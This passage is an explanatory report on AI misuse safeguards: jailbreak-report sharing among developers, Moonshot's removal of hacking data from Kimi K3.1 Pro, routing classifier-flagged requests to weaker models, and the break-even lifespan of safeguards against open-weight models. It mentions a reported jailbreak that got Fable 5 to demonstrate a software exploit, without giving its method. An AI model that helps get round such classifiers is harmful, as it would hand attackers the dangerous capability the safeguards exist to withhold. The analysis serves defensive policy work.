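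The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, runs the main information-sharing arrangement among these companies. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. According to the Forum's *Progress Update*, published in February 2026, they have since shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum planned to try the same with developers outside the group. The update does not include the number of jailbreaks shared or an estimate of the time or money saved.

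Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to turn its severity scale for jailbreaks into a common standard. It also plans to provide 24-hour monitoring of the channels people use to report jailbreaks.

Sharing jailbreak reports saves less when a jailbreak works on only one company's model. It could also make safeguards more alike. If every developer trains on the same collection, a new family of jailbreaks missing from it may get past all of their classifiers, and a false or tampered report could cause errors in all of them. Developers can limit these risks by checking shared reports and continuing to look for jailbreaks on their own.

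### Removing dangerous training data

The measures so far are meant to stop harmful requests. A developer can instead make the model less useful to attackers who get past the classifier, which reduces the harm from each missed attack. This has no running cost and doesn't wrongly block anyone's request. It also works on open-weight models, whose users can remove any classifier.

The Chinese developer Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model announced in October 2026. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model's hacking ability kept rising during training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

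It then tested whether the model could exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, with three attempts at each task. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model 81.0%. The failure rate doubled, but an attacker would still get working results most of the time. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the gain over that model.

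The likely reason is that much of the skill needed to exploit software is ordinary programming skill, so removing more of it would make the model worse at work that customers pay for. Data removal might work better for dangerous knowledge with few everyday uses, but this experiment doesn't test that. Moonshot ran it on its own benchmark, and the result for hacking shouldn't be applied to biology.

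One developer's restraint has a limited effect because an attacker could use another developer's model. DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

### Sending risky requests to a weaker model

At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 answered the requests that Fable 5's classifiers blocked. Blocked biology requests now go to Opus 5, while those about offensive hacking still go to Opus 4.8. Each model has its own safeguards.

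Routing flagged requests to a weaker model, instead of refusing them, reduces the harm from false positives. If the weaker model's answer is worth 80% as much to an honest user as the stronger model's, each false positive loses the user only a fifth as much value as a refusal would. The developer could then accept five times as many false positives for the same total loss, and so could set a lower threshold for flagging requests.

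Suppose a classifier's scores for harmful and harmless requests follow two bell curves of equal width, with centres three standard deviations apart. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it misses 25% of harmful requests, and at 5% it misses 8.8%. Routing makes the stricter 5% setting practical without any improvement to the classifier.

Anthropic used this freedom when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. It says waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The early release was better for people using Fable 5 to write software.

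Routing helps people much less when their work falls in the blocked area. Anthropic still doesn't recommend Fable 5 for professional biology research or drug development. Companies that use the model through its API must set up routing themselves, and until they do, blocked requests get no answer. The classifiers read files and search results as well as the user's message, so a user can trigger a block without typing anything suspicious.

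The weaker model also has to be unable to do the dangerous task, since otherwise routing a request to it prevents nothing. But honest users lose most of the benefit if it is very weak. Developers have to revisit this choice whenever they replace the weaker model.

### How long a safeguard has to last

Classifiers protect only models that a developer runs on its own computers. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't recall it, monitor its use or repair its safeguards. The Decoder quotes a warning that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". If an open model can do what a hosted model's classifier blocks, an attacker can use the open model instead of trying to break the classifier.

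That gap can close quickly. The previous model, Kimi K3, came out in July 2026 and was far behind leading US models at exploiting software flaws. One possible reason, according to The Decoder, is that Moonshot trained it on Claude's answers, where Anthropic's classifiers had blocked advanced hacking. The White House's science adviser has accused Moonshot of such copying. If The Decoder is right, classifiers on a hosted model can also slow the spread of dangerous skills to open models. But by October, Moonshot's score on its own test had risen from 33.3% to 81.0%, so any delay was short.

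Moonshot says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. An open model that meets this condition could trail closed models by as little as three months.

The useful life of a safeguard determines whether it is worth building. Let F be the cost of building it, S the monthly cost of running it, including the burden on honest users, and H the harm it prevents each month until an open model catches up. The safeguard pays for itself if the gap lasts longer than:

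F / (H − S)

With invented values of $2 million for F, $500,000 for S and $1 million for H, the break-even point is four months, so a three-month gap would be too short. For a weapon that could kill many people, H might be so large that even a gap of a few weeks would justify the cost.

One argument for delay is that defenders can use the time to fix software flaws. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, two months before it released Fable 5 to the public. Some of the benefit lasts, because any flaws those organisations fixed in that time stay fixed after attackers get an equally capable model. Moonshot likewise argues that hacking ability should spread gradually. The argument is weaker for biology, where a few months may not be enough to develop and distribute a vaccine.

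The engineer who switched to GLM 5.3 takes the opposing view that criminals use unprotected models while honest people wait for approval. The Fable 5 suspension gives this argument some support. The bypass that Amazon's researchers reported got Fable 5 to demonstrate how to exploit one software flaw, but all eight other models that Anthropic tested, including Moonshot's older Kimi K2.7, could do the same. Blocking that task in Fable 5 therefore no longer kept the help from attackers, yet fixing the bypass added false positives.

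Which view is right depends on the task, since open models may match a hosted model at finding simple flaws long before they match it at designing complex attacks. Anthropic's severity scale accounts for this. A jailbreak that let a model find the Log4Shell flaw would have scored high in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, but scores zero now that every scanner detects it.

A developer could regularly check what open models can do and stop its classifiers from blocking tasks those models already do well. Anthropic says it wants Fable 5 to find flaws that many other models can find, so that defenders can fix them, but its wide safety margin still blocks a large fraction of such requests.
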